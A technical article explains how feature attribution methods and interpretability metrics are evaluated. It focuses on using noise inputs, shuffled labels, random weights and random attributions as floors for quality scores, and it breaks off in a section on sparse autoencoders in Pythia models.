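# Pure-noise inputs as a floor for judging feature attributions

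## Attribution scores, quality scores and five ways to remove the signal

Feature attribution methods explain the output of a machine-learning model. Given a trained model and one input, a method assigns each part of the input, such as a pixel, a word or a table column, a number for how much it contributed to the output. Engineers use these numbers to debug models, and a doctor might use them to see which region of a scan led a network to suggest a diagnosis. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods, and Sarpong and Commey note in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) that two methods often give sharply different accounts of the same prediction.

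Choosing between feature attributions is difficult because nobody knows the correct scores for a model of realistic size. One remedy is to remove the signal, for instance by giving the model pure noise, and see what the evaluation returns. The result is a floor that a useful explanation should exceed.

### Attribution scores

A classifier is a network that assigns a probability to each label on a fixed list. Suppose one labels a photograph of several sheep as containing a cow. Each pixel is an input feature, so the attribution scores for the label "cow" form a map of the same shape as the photograph, usually displayed as a layer of colour over it. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) drew such a map for ResNet50, a widely used network. They found the high scores on the one black sheep in the flock and suggested that the network may have seen few black sheep in training.

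Suppose a hospital has a table with one row per patient and columns for age, blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol, and a model that predicts each patient's risk of heart attack from their row. The model gives one man a risk of 0.40, and gives 0.10 to an imaginary patient with average values in every column. An attribution method might return +0.15 for the man's age, +0.10 for his blood pressure, +0.08 for smoking and −0.03 for cholesterol. These scores describe how the model calculated his risk, not the medical causes of that risk. They are specific to this man and this model, so another patient would get different scores.

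In symbols, let $F$ be the model's output for one label and $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ the input. An attribution method takes $F$ and $x$ and returns scores $a_1, \dots, a_n$, one per input feature. The simplest method is the gradient,

$$a_i = \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ changes slightly and the others stay put. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) puts it in terms of pixels: where the gradient is large, a small change would alter the prediction most. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivated the idea with a linear model, $F(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$, in which the size of the weight $w_i$ is an obvious measure of importance. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any given input a linear function approximates it, and the gradient supplies that function's weights.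 For their maps they dropped the sign and, in colour images, kept the largest of a pixel's three values.

People who work with linear models often inspect the product of a weight and the feature's value. The counterpart for a network is gradient times input:

$$a_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Both formulas use the slope at a single point, so they can miss a feature's effect where the model is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, $F(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$, then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient and gradient times input both assign the feature zero, even though changing the input to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

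Their own method, integrated gradients, needs a reference input $x'$, an "empty" input against which to measure contributions. For photographs they used a black image. The method moves in a straight line from $x'$ to $x$ and accumulates the slope along the way:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha.$$

In the example, the reference input is 0 and the input is 2, so the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The integral is therefore ½. Multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the feature a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over about 20 to 300 points on the line.

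Shapley values come from cooperative game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when we add that feature to those already present, taken over all the orders in which the features could be added. Calculating it requires a rule for what replaces the features that are still absent.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values share a property called completeness. It requires the attribution scores to add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the reference input:

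$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i = F(x) - F(x').$$

The hospital example satisfies completeness, since 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.08 − 0.03 = 0.30 = 0.40 − 0.10. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that completeness gives the size and sign of a score a meaning. In the example, the man's age accounts for fifteen percentage points of his extra risk. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness by the fundamental theorem of calculus, because adding up the slope along a line gives the total change between its ends. Gradient times input does not satisfy it outside linear models. With $F(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$, input (1, 1) and reference input (0, 0), gradient times input gives scores of 1 and 1, which add up to 2, although the output rises by only 1. Integrated gradients gives ½ and ½, which add up to 1.

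Completeness fixes the sum of the attribution scores but not how it is divided among the features. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, describe the problem as one equation with as many unknowns as there are features, so infinitely many sets of scores solve it. Even principled methods can divide the sum differently. Sundararajan and colleagues considered the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with input (1, 3) and reference input (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives the whole change of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the straight line from the reference to the input, and only the smaller value affects the output. Shapley values give ½ to each feature, because neither raises the output until the other is present. Both answers satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that preferring one to the other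 seems "somewhat subjective".

### Quality scores

A quality score is an evaluation's rating of a whole explanation, or of a method when averaged over many explanations. Quality scores and attribution scores are easy to mix up because both tend to lie between 0 and 1. The 0.15 for the man's age is an attribution score for one column of one patient's record, whereas a quality score of 0.7 would rate the method that produced the 0.15.

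**Agreement with features known to matter.** An evaluator who has reason to believe that certain input features matter can check whether they get high attribution scores. In the pointing game, people draw a box around the object in a photograph, and the method scores a hit if its highest-scoring pixel falls inside the box. This test can penalize a correct method, because the box records where people see the object, which may not be what the classifier uses. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognizes a car by the road under it, where a method that correctly highlights the road scores a miss.

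An evaluator can avoid human judgement by building the task. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, mark each feature $j$ with $g_j = 1$ if it matters and $g_j = 0$ if it does not, ignoring for the moment whether it pushes the output up or down, scale the attribution scores to lie between −1 and 1, and compute

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |a_j|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |g_j|}.$$

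Precision is the share of the total attribution that lands on features that matter. Recall is the average attribution those features receive, where the maximum is 1. The F1 score is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum. Suppose the first two of four features matter, and a method gives the four features attributions of 1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0. Precision is then 1.2/1.5 = 0.8, recall is 1.2/2 = 0.6 and F1 is about 0.69.

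However, designing the data is not enough to determine the correct attribution. A network trained to recognize squares may classify every square correctly using only the corners, ignoring the rest of the square even though it is relevant to the task. Zhang and colleagues therefore also set their networks' weights by hand. This makes the correct attribution known for small artificial networks, but not for the networks people want to explain.

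**Fidelity metrics.** A fidelity metric does without a list of important features. It checks the attribution scores against the model's own behaviour when someone removes or alters parts of the input. The most common pair is deletion and insertion, in the form that Petsiuk and colleagues gave them. Deletion works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels by attribution score, highest first.
2. Record the probability that the model gives to its predicted label for the intact image.
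3. Set the next batch of pixels in the ranking to a constant value, such as black, and record the probability again.
4. Repeat until no pixels are left, plot the probability against the fraction removed, and take the area under the curve.

A low area is good because it means the probability fell sharply as soon as the supposedly important pixels were removed. If removing four equal batches of pixels lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and then 0, the area is about 0.31 when the points are joined with straight lines. For insertion, the evaluator starts with a heavily blurred copy of the image, restores the original pixels in order of rank, and again takes the area under the curve, but a high value is now good.

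Insertion uses a blurred background because an oval patch of real pixels on a plain one has a sharp outline, which may lead the classifier to report a balloon. Blurring softens that outline. In deletion a blur would do too little, since a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings. Both calculations use only the order of the attribution scores, so two methods that rank the pixels identically get identical results even if their scores differ in size. The metrics also apply to data other than images. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) extends them to models that predict a quantity, and for the hospital's table an evaluator could replace the man's values one column at a time with those of the average patient.

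**Auto-interpretability scores.** Some explanations describe a unit inside the model rather than parts of an input. Researchers who study language models often train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output) as a few active units out of many. They hope that each unit will respond to something recognizable, such as legal language. To explain a unit, they have a second language model write a description based on passages where the unit is strongly active. They then give a language model the description and new passages, and have it predict where the unit will be active. The auto-interpretability score measures how well these predictions match the recorded activity, for example as a correlation. The score grades a written description and doesn't involve attribution scores, but it raises the same difficulty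 because nobody has a correct description of the unit to compare against.

### Why 0.7 is hard to read

If the right answer were available, a quality score would show how far an attribution fell short of it, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The score would still need to be compared with a baseline. In the example with four features, a procedure that ignores the model and gives every feature an attribution score of 1 has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The method under test scores only slightly higher, with an F1 of 0.69.

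Fidelity metrics are even harder to interpret. No one knows the largest insertion area that any ordering of the pixels could reach for a given photograph and network, so the scale has no known maximum. The insertion curve ends at the probability for the complete image whatever the order, so even a meaningless ranking has some area under its curve, and zero is not a natural minimum.

The same method can get very different insertion scores on different image collections. Petsiuk and colleagues report an average of 0.727 on ImageNet photographs, using ResNet50, for their method RISE, which scores pixels by hiding random parts of the picture. A sliding window, which covers one square at a time and records the effect, gets 0.662. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), which averages over 100 images per collection, reports insertion scores for RISE of 0.978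 on MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits, and 0.50 on ImageNet. The survey attributes the difference to image size, since a larger picture needs more pixels back before the classifier recovers. A score of 0.7 would beat every method in the survey on ImageNet, but on MNIST it would be lower than even the 0.807 of LIME, an older method that fits a simple model around each input.

An experimenter also can't tell from a poor score alone what caused it. Sundararajan and colleagues observed that the output may drop after someone alters pixels merely because the network never saw such an unnatural picture in training. They found that every empirical evaluation they could think of failed to separate side effects of altering the data from faults in the model and faults in the attribution method, so they argued from axioms such as completeness. An experimenter who wants to keep measuring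 can instead look for the bottom of the scale by repeating the measurement under a null condition, a version of the experiment that removes the signal in question.

### The five null conditions

An evaluation starts with training inputs $X$ and labels $y$. Training on them sets the weights $\theta$, the adjustable numbers inside the model $F_\theta$. For an input $x$, the attribution method then returns scores $a = A(F_\theta, x)$, and the evaluator computes a quality score $Q(a, F_\theta, x)$. A null condition introduces random material at one of these stages and leaves the rest of the procedure unchanged. The choice of stage determines which claim the experiment can test.

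| Null condition | Randomized | Held fixed | Claim it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise inputs | The input $x$ | Trained weights, attribution method, quality measure | The quality score on real inputs depends on their content |
| Noise features | Some or all columns of $X$ | Labels, any remaining columns, architecture, training procedure | High attribution scores single out features with a real relation to the outcome |
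| Shuffled labels | The pairing of $X$ with $y$ in training | Training inputs, architecture, attribution method, inputs to explain | Explanations depend on the relation between inputs and labels |
| Random weights | Some or all of $\theta$ | Architecture, attribution method, inputs to explain | Explanations depend on what the model learned |
| Random attributions | The scores $a$ | Trained model, input, quality measure | The method's scores carry information that a chance assignment lacks |

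An experimenter makes a noise input for the sheep classifier by drawing every pixel independently from some distribution, such as a bell curve with the mean and spread of pixels in real photographs. For a language model, the equivalent is a string of random words, or random vectors in place of those that normally encode words. The choice of distribution is part of the definition because independent pixels give featureless static, while smoothed noise contains soft blobs that a network may respond to. The classifier cannot decline to answer, and its probabilities add up to one for static as they do for sheep. Suppose it gives some static a probability of 0.6 for "jellyfish" and gives the black image almost zero. By completeness, integrated gradients must then assign the pixels scores that add up to about 0.6. Nonzero attribution scores on a noise input are therefore not errors, and noise and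 real data have to be compared by their quality scores.

Noise features are added before training. The hospital's analyst puts a column of random numbers alongside blood pressure and smoking, then trains the model on the full table so that it can learn to ignore the noise. In the extreme version, every column is random and only the outcomes are real. The claim under test is about the data, and the distinction from *AttributionLab* applies here too. A model that has memorized its training rows may well use the random column. A method that gives the column a high score is then right about the model, even though the column has no connection with heart attacks.

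To shuffle labels, the experimenter permutes the label column, so each diagnosis occurs as often as before but belongs to a random patient. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) trained networks on such data until the networks fitted more than 95% of the training labels. A large network can do this by memorizing the labels, and accuracy on new inputs stayed at chance. They then compared explanations of the normal model and the memorizing model on the same test inputs. In their medical example, if an explanation stays the same after someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, it explained nothing about the relation between a scan and its correct diagnosis.

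Randomizing the weights requires no retraining. The experimenter replaces the trained weights with random ones throughout the network, layer by layer starting from the output, or in only one layer. This removes what the randomized layers learned but leaves the architecture (the number of layers and how they connect) and the input image unchanged.

Adebayo and colleagues used what they called randomization tests to check whether shuffling labels or randomizing weights changes the explanations. A floor uses the same two conditions but compares quality scores. The results can differ, because an explanation may change completely while its quality score stays the same.

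Random attributions take the least computation of the five. The experimenter draws a random number for each pixel without using the model, sorts the pixels by it, and runs deletion or insertion in that order. The model, the photograph and the way the metric fills in missing pixels all stay the same, so any advantage a method has over the random order must come from its ranking. The experimenter also needs to specify the spatial pattern of the random draw, because scattered single pixels and compact patches damage a picture differently.

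One null condition cannot replace another. An edge detector, a comparison that Adebayo and colleagues also draw, would produce quite different maps for a photograph of sheep and for static, because its output depends on the content of the input. But it doesn't use the model, so randomizing the model's weights would leave its maps unchanged.

### Two meanings of "baseline"

Authors in this field use "baseline" both for the reference input and for a level of performance to beat. Sundararajan and colleagues use the first sense when they call the black image a baseline. Sarpong and Commey use the first sense throughout, but they also use the second when they describe a test in which an evaluator removes the highest-scoring features, retrains the model, and compares the loss of accuracy with the loss from a "baseline" that removes the same share of features at random.

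The ambiguity is worst in the phrase "random baseline". Wang and colleagues list an image of random pixel values among the possible reference inputs for integrated gradients, so the phrase can refer to part of the attribution method. In a comparison of deletion scores, it usually refers to random attributions, which form a floor. The terms "reference input" and "floor" distinguish the two meanings.

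The reference input and the floor also play different parts in the calculation. For the function $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey show that moving the reference input from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the integrated gradients from (½, ½) to (0, 1), with the same model and the same prediction. In the second case $x_1$ starts at its final value, so all the credit goes to $x_2$. An evaluator who changes the reference input is therefore in effect testing a different method, and has to measure its floor again under every null condition except random attributions, where the method never runs. Changing the floor alters no attribution score, only the judgement about whether a given quality score is good.

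## Why a score obtained on noise should be a floor

Suppose an attribution method gets a quality score of 0.70 on photographs and 0.65 on static. The natural conclusion is that the content of the photographs accounts for little of the 0.70. That conclusion rests on three premises:

1. Noise contains nothing for an explanation to find.
2. Any quality score that a method reaches on noise therefore comes from somewhere else: chance, the metric, the model's architecture, or the flexibility of the procedure that produces the explanations.
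3. These other sources also contribute to the score on real data.

If all three hold, a score on real data is evidence for an explanation only to the extent that it exceeds the score on noise.

A little algebra shows what happens when a premise fails. Divide each quality score into a part $s$, which the method earns by finding something, and a part $c$ from every other source. Then

$$Q_{\text{real}} - Q_{\text{noise}} = (s_{\text{real}} - s_{\text{noise}}) + (c_{\text{real}} - c_{\text{noise}}).$$

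When noise contains nothing to find, $s_{\text{noise}}$ is zero. Otherwise, the subtraction takes away credit that the method deserves. The second bracket disappears only if the other sources contribute as much on noise as on real data, which is a stronger claim than that they contribute something. If they contribute unequally, the difference can be too large or too small. Treating the score as a sum is also a simplification, since most quality scores have a ceiling. A method that scores 0.95 out of 1 on noise can gain at most 0.05 on real data, however good it is.

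### Where a score on noise comes from

The best-known demonstration is a 2009 neuroscience experiment, described in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025). Researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis reported places in the fish's brain where the signal predicted the emotional situations. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, 100 independent tests on pure noise produce five findings on average, and the probability of at least one is 99.4%.

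An explanation method has similar freedom if it can choose among many candidate explanations. Méloux and colleagues argue that a method is more likely to find a spurious explanation that happens to fit when the set of candidates is larger and more complex. They replaced the weights of BERT, a language model, with random ones and gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. Several directions in its activations still correlated with whether a review was positive. Some of that correlation may come from the text, because the sentences were real and even a random network turns different words into different activations. Noise inputs would remove this source too.

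Architecture can also produce a pattern that doesn't come from the data. A convolutional network slides small filters across a picture, so a pixel in the middle feeds into more of the later units than a pixel at the border. Gradients therefore tend to be larger near the centre, whatever the picture shows.

### How much chance alone delivers

Chance is the one source that an evaluator can calculate in advance. Suppose an input has 100 features, of which 10 matter, and the quality score is the number of important features among a method's ten highest attribution scores. If the method picks its top ten at random, the probability that exactly $k$ of them matter is

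$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{10}{k}\binom{90}{10-k}}{\binom{100}{10}}.$$

| Important features in a random top ten | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33.0% |
| 1 | 40.8% |
| 2 | 20.2% |
| 3 | 5.2% |
| 4 or more | 0.8% |

By chance, a method would find one important feature per input on average, and three or more about 6% of the time. Finding three in a single input is therefore better than the usual chance result, but not by enough to be convincing. Finding four would be much harder to explain by chance.

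The chance level also depends on how many features matter. If 50 of 100 features are important, a random top ten contains five of them on average, so a score of five out of ten is worthless there but could be excellent if far fewer features mattered. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, show how large this effect can be with realistic images. They took photographs of two similar bird species and reassigned the labels at random, so the original pictures could not predict them. They then altered part of every photograph in one of the new classes, for example by adding a watermark. A classifier can reach high accuracy on this data only by using the altered region, so nearly all the attribution should fall there.

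SHAP, a widely used family of methods for estimating Shapley values, did best in this test. On average, it placed 69% of its attribution inside regions that covered 40% of the picture. A random map would place about 40% there, because its share equals the region's share of the area. SHAP was thus only 29 percentage points above chance and 31 short of the expected 100%.

These calculations assume that a bad map is a random map, but real methods make systematic errors. Suppose people usually photograph objects in the middle of the frame, and a method gives central pixels higher scores for the architectural reason above. In a photograph, it finds three of the ten important features. The evaluator then replaces the photograph with static, leaves the ten marks where they were, and the method finds three again. Its score on the photograph is above the calculated chance level of one, but no higher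 than its score on noise. The main advantage of running the experiment instead of relying on a formula is that the noise score includes biases of the method and the network that the evaluator might not have thought to model.

### A faithful explanation of a meaningless input

The premise that noise contains nothing to find looks obvious. It is false for some quality scores, and a linear model with three features is enough to show why. Let

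$$F(x) = 3x_1 - x_3,$$

with a reference input of zero and the noise input $(0.5, -1.2, 0.8)$. The gradient is $(3, 0, -1)$, so gradient times input gives attribution scores of $(1.5, 0, -0.8)$. They add up to 0.7, which is the model's output. The table shows what happens when an evaluator sets each feature to zero in turn.

| Feature | Value | Attribution score | Output after removal | Fall in output |
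|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.8 | 1.5 |
| $x_2$ | −1.2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| $x_3$ | 0.8 | −0.8 | 1.5 | −0.8 |

Every attribution score equals the change that the removal causes. A fidelity metric that correlates the two would therefore return 1, its maximum, for a random input and a real one alike. If the noise score were the floor, a perfect explanation of this model would get no credit, and no other method could exceed the floor.

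A random input contains no information about sheep or patients, but the model does as much arithmetic on it as on real data. A fidelity metric measures whether the attribution scores describe that arithmetic correctly.

Noise inputs can supply a floor for quality scores that depend on known signal, such as overlap with marked features, and for scores that grade meaning. If a written description such as "responds to legal language" earns a good auto-interpretability score when the model receives Gaussian noise instead of text, the score can't be measuring a response to legal language. For fidelity metrics, the evaluator should keep the real input and randomize the attribution scores.

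The same attribution can score well on a fidelity metric and badly on a known-signal metric. Suppose a blood-pressure monitor's reading $x_1$ is the true pressure plus an error, and a second instrument's reading $x_2$ is the error alone. If a patient's risk depends on the true pressure, a good model would use $x_1 - x_2$. The second reading is unrelated to the risk, but subtracting it removes the error from the first. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists Shapley values, integrated gradients and LIME among the many methods that give suppressors nonzero importance. A known-signal metric that marks only features related to the outcome would penalize this, while a fidelity metric would reward it because removing $x_2$ changes the model's output.

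The perfect agreement in the table also depends on the model being a sum. Zhou and colleagues point out that removal tests give misleading results for an OR function, which outputs 1 if either of two inputs is active. When both are active, removing one leaves the output at 1, so whichever input is removed first appears useless. A fidelity score below its maximum may therefore reflect a fault in the test rather than in the explanation, on both noise and real data.

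### Noise is unfamiliar to the model

The argument also requires chance, metric, architecture and flexibility to have the same effect on noise as on real data. But noise is very different from anything in the training set, so the model may behave differently on it.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that networks' predictions on unfamiliar inputs often drift towards a constant, although researchers had long expected them to be erratic and overconfident. The constant is close to the best prediction a network could make without seeing the input, which for a classifier means the frequency of each label in the training data. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a small model to tell the training data from the test data and used its confidence. Across eight datasets of images and text, the more easily the small model could tell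 the training and test data apart, the closer the main network's predictions came to the constant.

They also looked for the cause inside networks trained on MNIST and on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker activations in the later layers, so the network's fixed bias terms determined most of the output. The pattern had exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are designed to fool a network. Most of the test sets contained recognizable material such as sketches or altered photographs, so an experimenter still has to check how a particular model responds to pure noise.

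Quality scores can be misleading when a classifier reverts to a constant prediction on static. With 1,000 equally common labels, complete reversion would give every label a probability of 0.001. Blacking out pixels would barely change that probability, so the area under the deletion curve would be about 0.001 for any ranking of the pixels. A low deletion area counts as good, so every method would appear to explain static better than it explains a photograph of sheep. The insertion area would also be about 0.001, which counts as very bad.

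Known-signal scores fail less visibly, but they can still mislead. If the network barely responds to noise, its gradients may be tiny. Evaluators often rescale attribution scores to a fixed range before grading them, which makes the map look as vivid as any other. A bias that appears only when the later layers respond strongly would affect the real score but not the noise score, so the floor would be too low and the method would look better than it is.

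Real data have the same problem, because a half-deleted photograph is unfamiliar too. Zhang and colleagues built this problem into one of their networks with hand-set weights, which counts pixels of certain colours. They added channels that switch on at any other colour and feed into the counting stage through random connections, so the output becomes unpredictable when a new colour appears. They showed that the usual tests, which alter an input and watch the output, become unreliable in this simulation.

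An experimenter can reduce the mismatch by making the noise resemble the data. Shuffling the pixels of a real photograph, for example, keeps its colours and brightness but destroys the shapes. However, a classifier might recognize a beach from the proportions of blue and yellow, which shuffling preserves. The model is likely to treat noise more like real data when the two are similar, but such noise is also more likely to contain features the model can use. Reporting the model's output probabilities on the noise, and repeating the comparison with more than one kind, at least shows whether the floor depends heavily on the choice of noise.

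### Scores below the floor and above it

The floor is an empirical comparison, usually an average over many noise inputs, rather than a mathematical lower bound, so some scores will fall below it by luck. In the example with 100 features, a random top ten contains no important feature a third of the time, although it contains one on average.

A correct method can even score below the floor consistently. When a classifier recognizes a car by the road under it, a correct method highlights the road and scores zero in the pointing game on photographs of cars. On static, its highest attribution score may land anywhere. If the car's box covers a fifth of the picture and every position is equally likely, the method scores a hit 20% of the time. The better result on static does not make the method's explanation of the photographs wrong, but it does mean that the pointing game provides no evidence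 in the method's favour.

A quality score must exceed the floor to be used as evidence, but a method whose score does not exceed it may still be right about the model.

A method can score above the floor without reflecting the model's reasoning, because real data differ from noise in many ways unrelated to that reasoning. An edge detector, for example, never uses the classifier, yet it could pass the comparison because an image of a sheep has outlines that static lacks. Sarpong and Commey make a similar point about randomization tests, which a method can pass and still be uninformative for the task.

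Success with one model is also weak evidence of success with others. Zhang and colleagues call a method faithful for a class of models if its quality score reaches a chosen threshold $\gamma$ on every model in the class, so a lower score on a single model refutes the claim. Méloux and colleagues, writing about comparisons with randomized networks, call the removal of spurious findings "a very low bar" for the field.

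### A theorem about random guessing

A useful attribution method should beat chance, and this requirement is worth stating because some methods can fail it. Bilodeau and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2024) that complete and linear attribution methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The result holds for moderately rich classes of models, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy.

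Completeness has the meaning given earlier. Linearity, in the form that the proof needs, concerns models that are a sum of separate functions, one per feature:

$$F(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_n(x_n).$$

Each feature must get the score that its own function would get alone. Together, the two properties leave no freedom for such models, because they force

$$a_i = f_i(x_i) - f_i(x'_i).$$

The score depends on the function's values at the input and the reference input, not on what the function does around the input.

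Now take one feature, an input of 1 and a reference input of 0, and compare two models. Model A is $F(x) = x$. Model B rises twice as fast, reaches 1.5 at $x = 0.75$, and then falls, passing through 1 at $x = 1$. Two units of an ordinary neural network are enough to build it:

$$F(x) = 2\max(0, x) - 4\max(0, x - 0.75).$$

Both models output 0 at the reference input and 1 at the input being explained, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both. But a small increase in the feature raises model A's output and lowers model B's.

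Suppose someone sees the score of 1 and has to say whether a small increase would raise or lower the output. Whatever rule they use, they answer "raise" with some probability $p$, so they are right about model A with probability $p$ and about model B with probability $1-p$. The two success rates add up to 1, as they would if the person ignored the score and tossed a biased coin. This is what "random guessing" means in the theorem. No way of reading the scores can guarantee a better pair of success rates across the whole class of models.

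The general proof extends this construction. Whatever the function does near the input, we can bend it between there and the reference input to give the attribution score any value. With many features, we do the same to each $f_i$. The proof requires the reference input to lie outside the neighbourhood around the input, and the class of models to contain functions with enough bends. Linear models don't meet the second condition. Their attribution scores are $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, so anyone who knows the input can divide by $x_i - x'_i$ and recover the weights. In the earlier example, dividing $(1.5, 0, -0.8)$ by the noise values gives back 3, 0 and −1.

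The theorem also applies to practical questions. Bilodeau and colleagues name detecting spurious features and algorithmic recourse (advising people how to change a decision about them). If model B scored loan applications, an applicant told that a feature contributed +1 might increase it and get a worse result.

The theorem proves that models like B exist within the class, but not how often training produces them. It applies to methods with two particular properties and to their use for particular inferences. This makes it more specific than the summary by Méloux and colleagues, who describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a set of intuitive requirements across broad classes of models.

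The claim that "any method should beat this" requires first specifying the question the attribution is meant to answer. In models A and B, a score of 1 correctly gives the fall in output from returning the feature to 0, but it does not show the effect of small changes. The same attribution can therefore be perfect on a removal test and no better than chance on a question about small changes. The function $1 - \max(0, 1-x)$ was used earlier to argue against the gradient. At $x=2$, the gradient is zero and integrated gradients gives 1, but zero is the right answer for someone who wants to know the effect of a small change.

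Bilodeau and colleagues also suggest a stricter baseline than chance, which is to evaluate the model repeatedly. Once the question is defined, this can outperform more complex attribution methods. Moving the feature from 1 to 1.01 changes model A's output to 1.01 and model B's to 0.98, so one extra evaluation answers the question. A method that beats random guessing but does worse than this procedure is of little use for that question.

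The theorem does not apply to gradients, because they are not complete, but gradients have another limitation. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask how much an explanation narrows down the possible models. They start with all the functions in a class that make the observed prediction and keep those that would also produce the observed explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set has a lower Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit random labels. For the class of all differentiable functions, a gradient at one point is uninformative, because a function with that gradient can behave almost arbitrarily elsewhere. It becomes informative if the functions have small gradients and little curvature. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees in general but informative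 for shallow ones.

This standard is demanding. The gradient of model B at $x=1$ is −2, which correctly describes the effect of small changes even if it reveals little about the rest of the function. The standard suits an auditor who hopes to learn about a whole system from individual explanations, which is the kind of use Günther and colleagues have in mind. They propose that developers disclose how simple or robust a model is, or supply explanations that hold throughout a region around the input.

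Smoothness alone does not make every attribution method reliable. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, found that SHAP can give misleading scores even for regression models that have a limit on how fast the output can change. Model B also has such a limit, because its slope never exceeds 2 in either direction.

Enouen and Liu (2025) prove in *InstaSHAP* that SHAP succeeds at every test of a hypothesis about a class of models if and only if the class has no interactions between features. This seems to contradict the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, because model B has only one feature and therefore no interactions. But Enouen and Liu treat a Shapley value as a function of the input and assume that the reader has the scores for all values of $x$, whereas the reader in the impossibility theorem has the score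 at only one point. For model B, the full set of scores would reveal the peak at 0.75 and the fall after it.

Their result gives a practical check, which is to train an additive model (a sum of one-feature functions) on the same data as the network. If the additive model matches the network's accuracy, SHAP explanations are generally trustworthy for that dataset. Additive models often match networks on tabular data, but in their experiment on classifying birds in photographs, the additive model fell far short.

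## A language model fed Gaussian noise

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) measures a noise floor for auto-interpretability scores by giving language models random vectors in place of words. It also runs the evaluation on networks with random weights that receive ordinary text. Together, the comparisons show that a score can be far above the noise floor without being evidence that the model learned anything.

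### What the score grades

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. Each layer then updates this list in turn. The list at a given layer is the token's activation vector $x$. Individual entries of $x$ rarely correspond to anything recognizable. A common explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more concepts than the vector has entries by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few at a time.

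A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to recover those directions. It computes

$$h = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,h + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where $h$ has many more entries than $x$, and $f$ sets most of them to zero. Each entry of $h$ is a unit. The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines when a unit is active, and the decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ contains the direction that the unit adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts both to bring $\hat{x}$ close to $x$. Heap and colleagues used 64 units for every entry of $x$ and allowed 32 of them to be active on each token.

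Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, wrote the descriptions of the units, and the team graded each one with a procedure called fuzzing:

1. Collect passages and put marks around some of the tokens. In the correct examples, the marks surround tokens on which the unit was active. In the incorrect ones, they surround tokens on which it was inactive.
2. Give the language model the description and the marked passages, and have it judge which passages carry correct marks.
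3. Compute the probability that a randomly chosen correct example gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Statisticians call this number the AUROC.

If two correct examples get ratings of 0.9 and 0.6 and two incorrect ones get 0.7 and 0.2, the correct example has the higher rating in three of the four pairs of one correct and one incorrect example, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. Fuzzing takes less compute than predicting how strongly a unit responds to every token, and earlier work found that the two methods' scores correlate. The team scored 100 randomly chosen units per autoencoder.

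The score measures the quality of descriptions, not attributions, so the results do not show how well integrated gradients or SHAP would perform. The design still applies to attributions, because anyone who evaluates them also has to decide which part of the experiment to randomize.

### Five versions of one model

Pythia is a family of open language models whose developers also published the weights from before training. Heap and colleagues used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained separate autoencoders on five versions of each model.

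| Version | Weights in the layers | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
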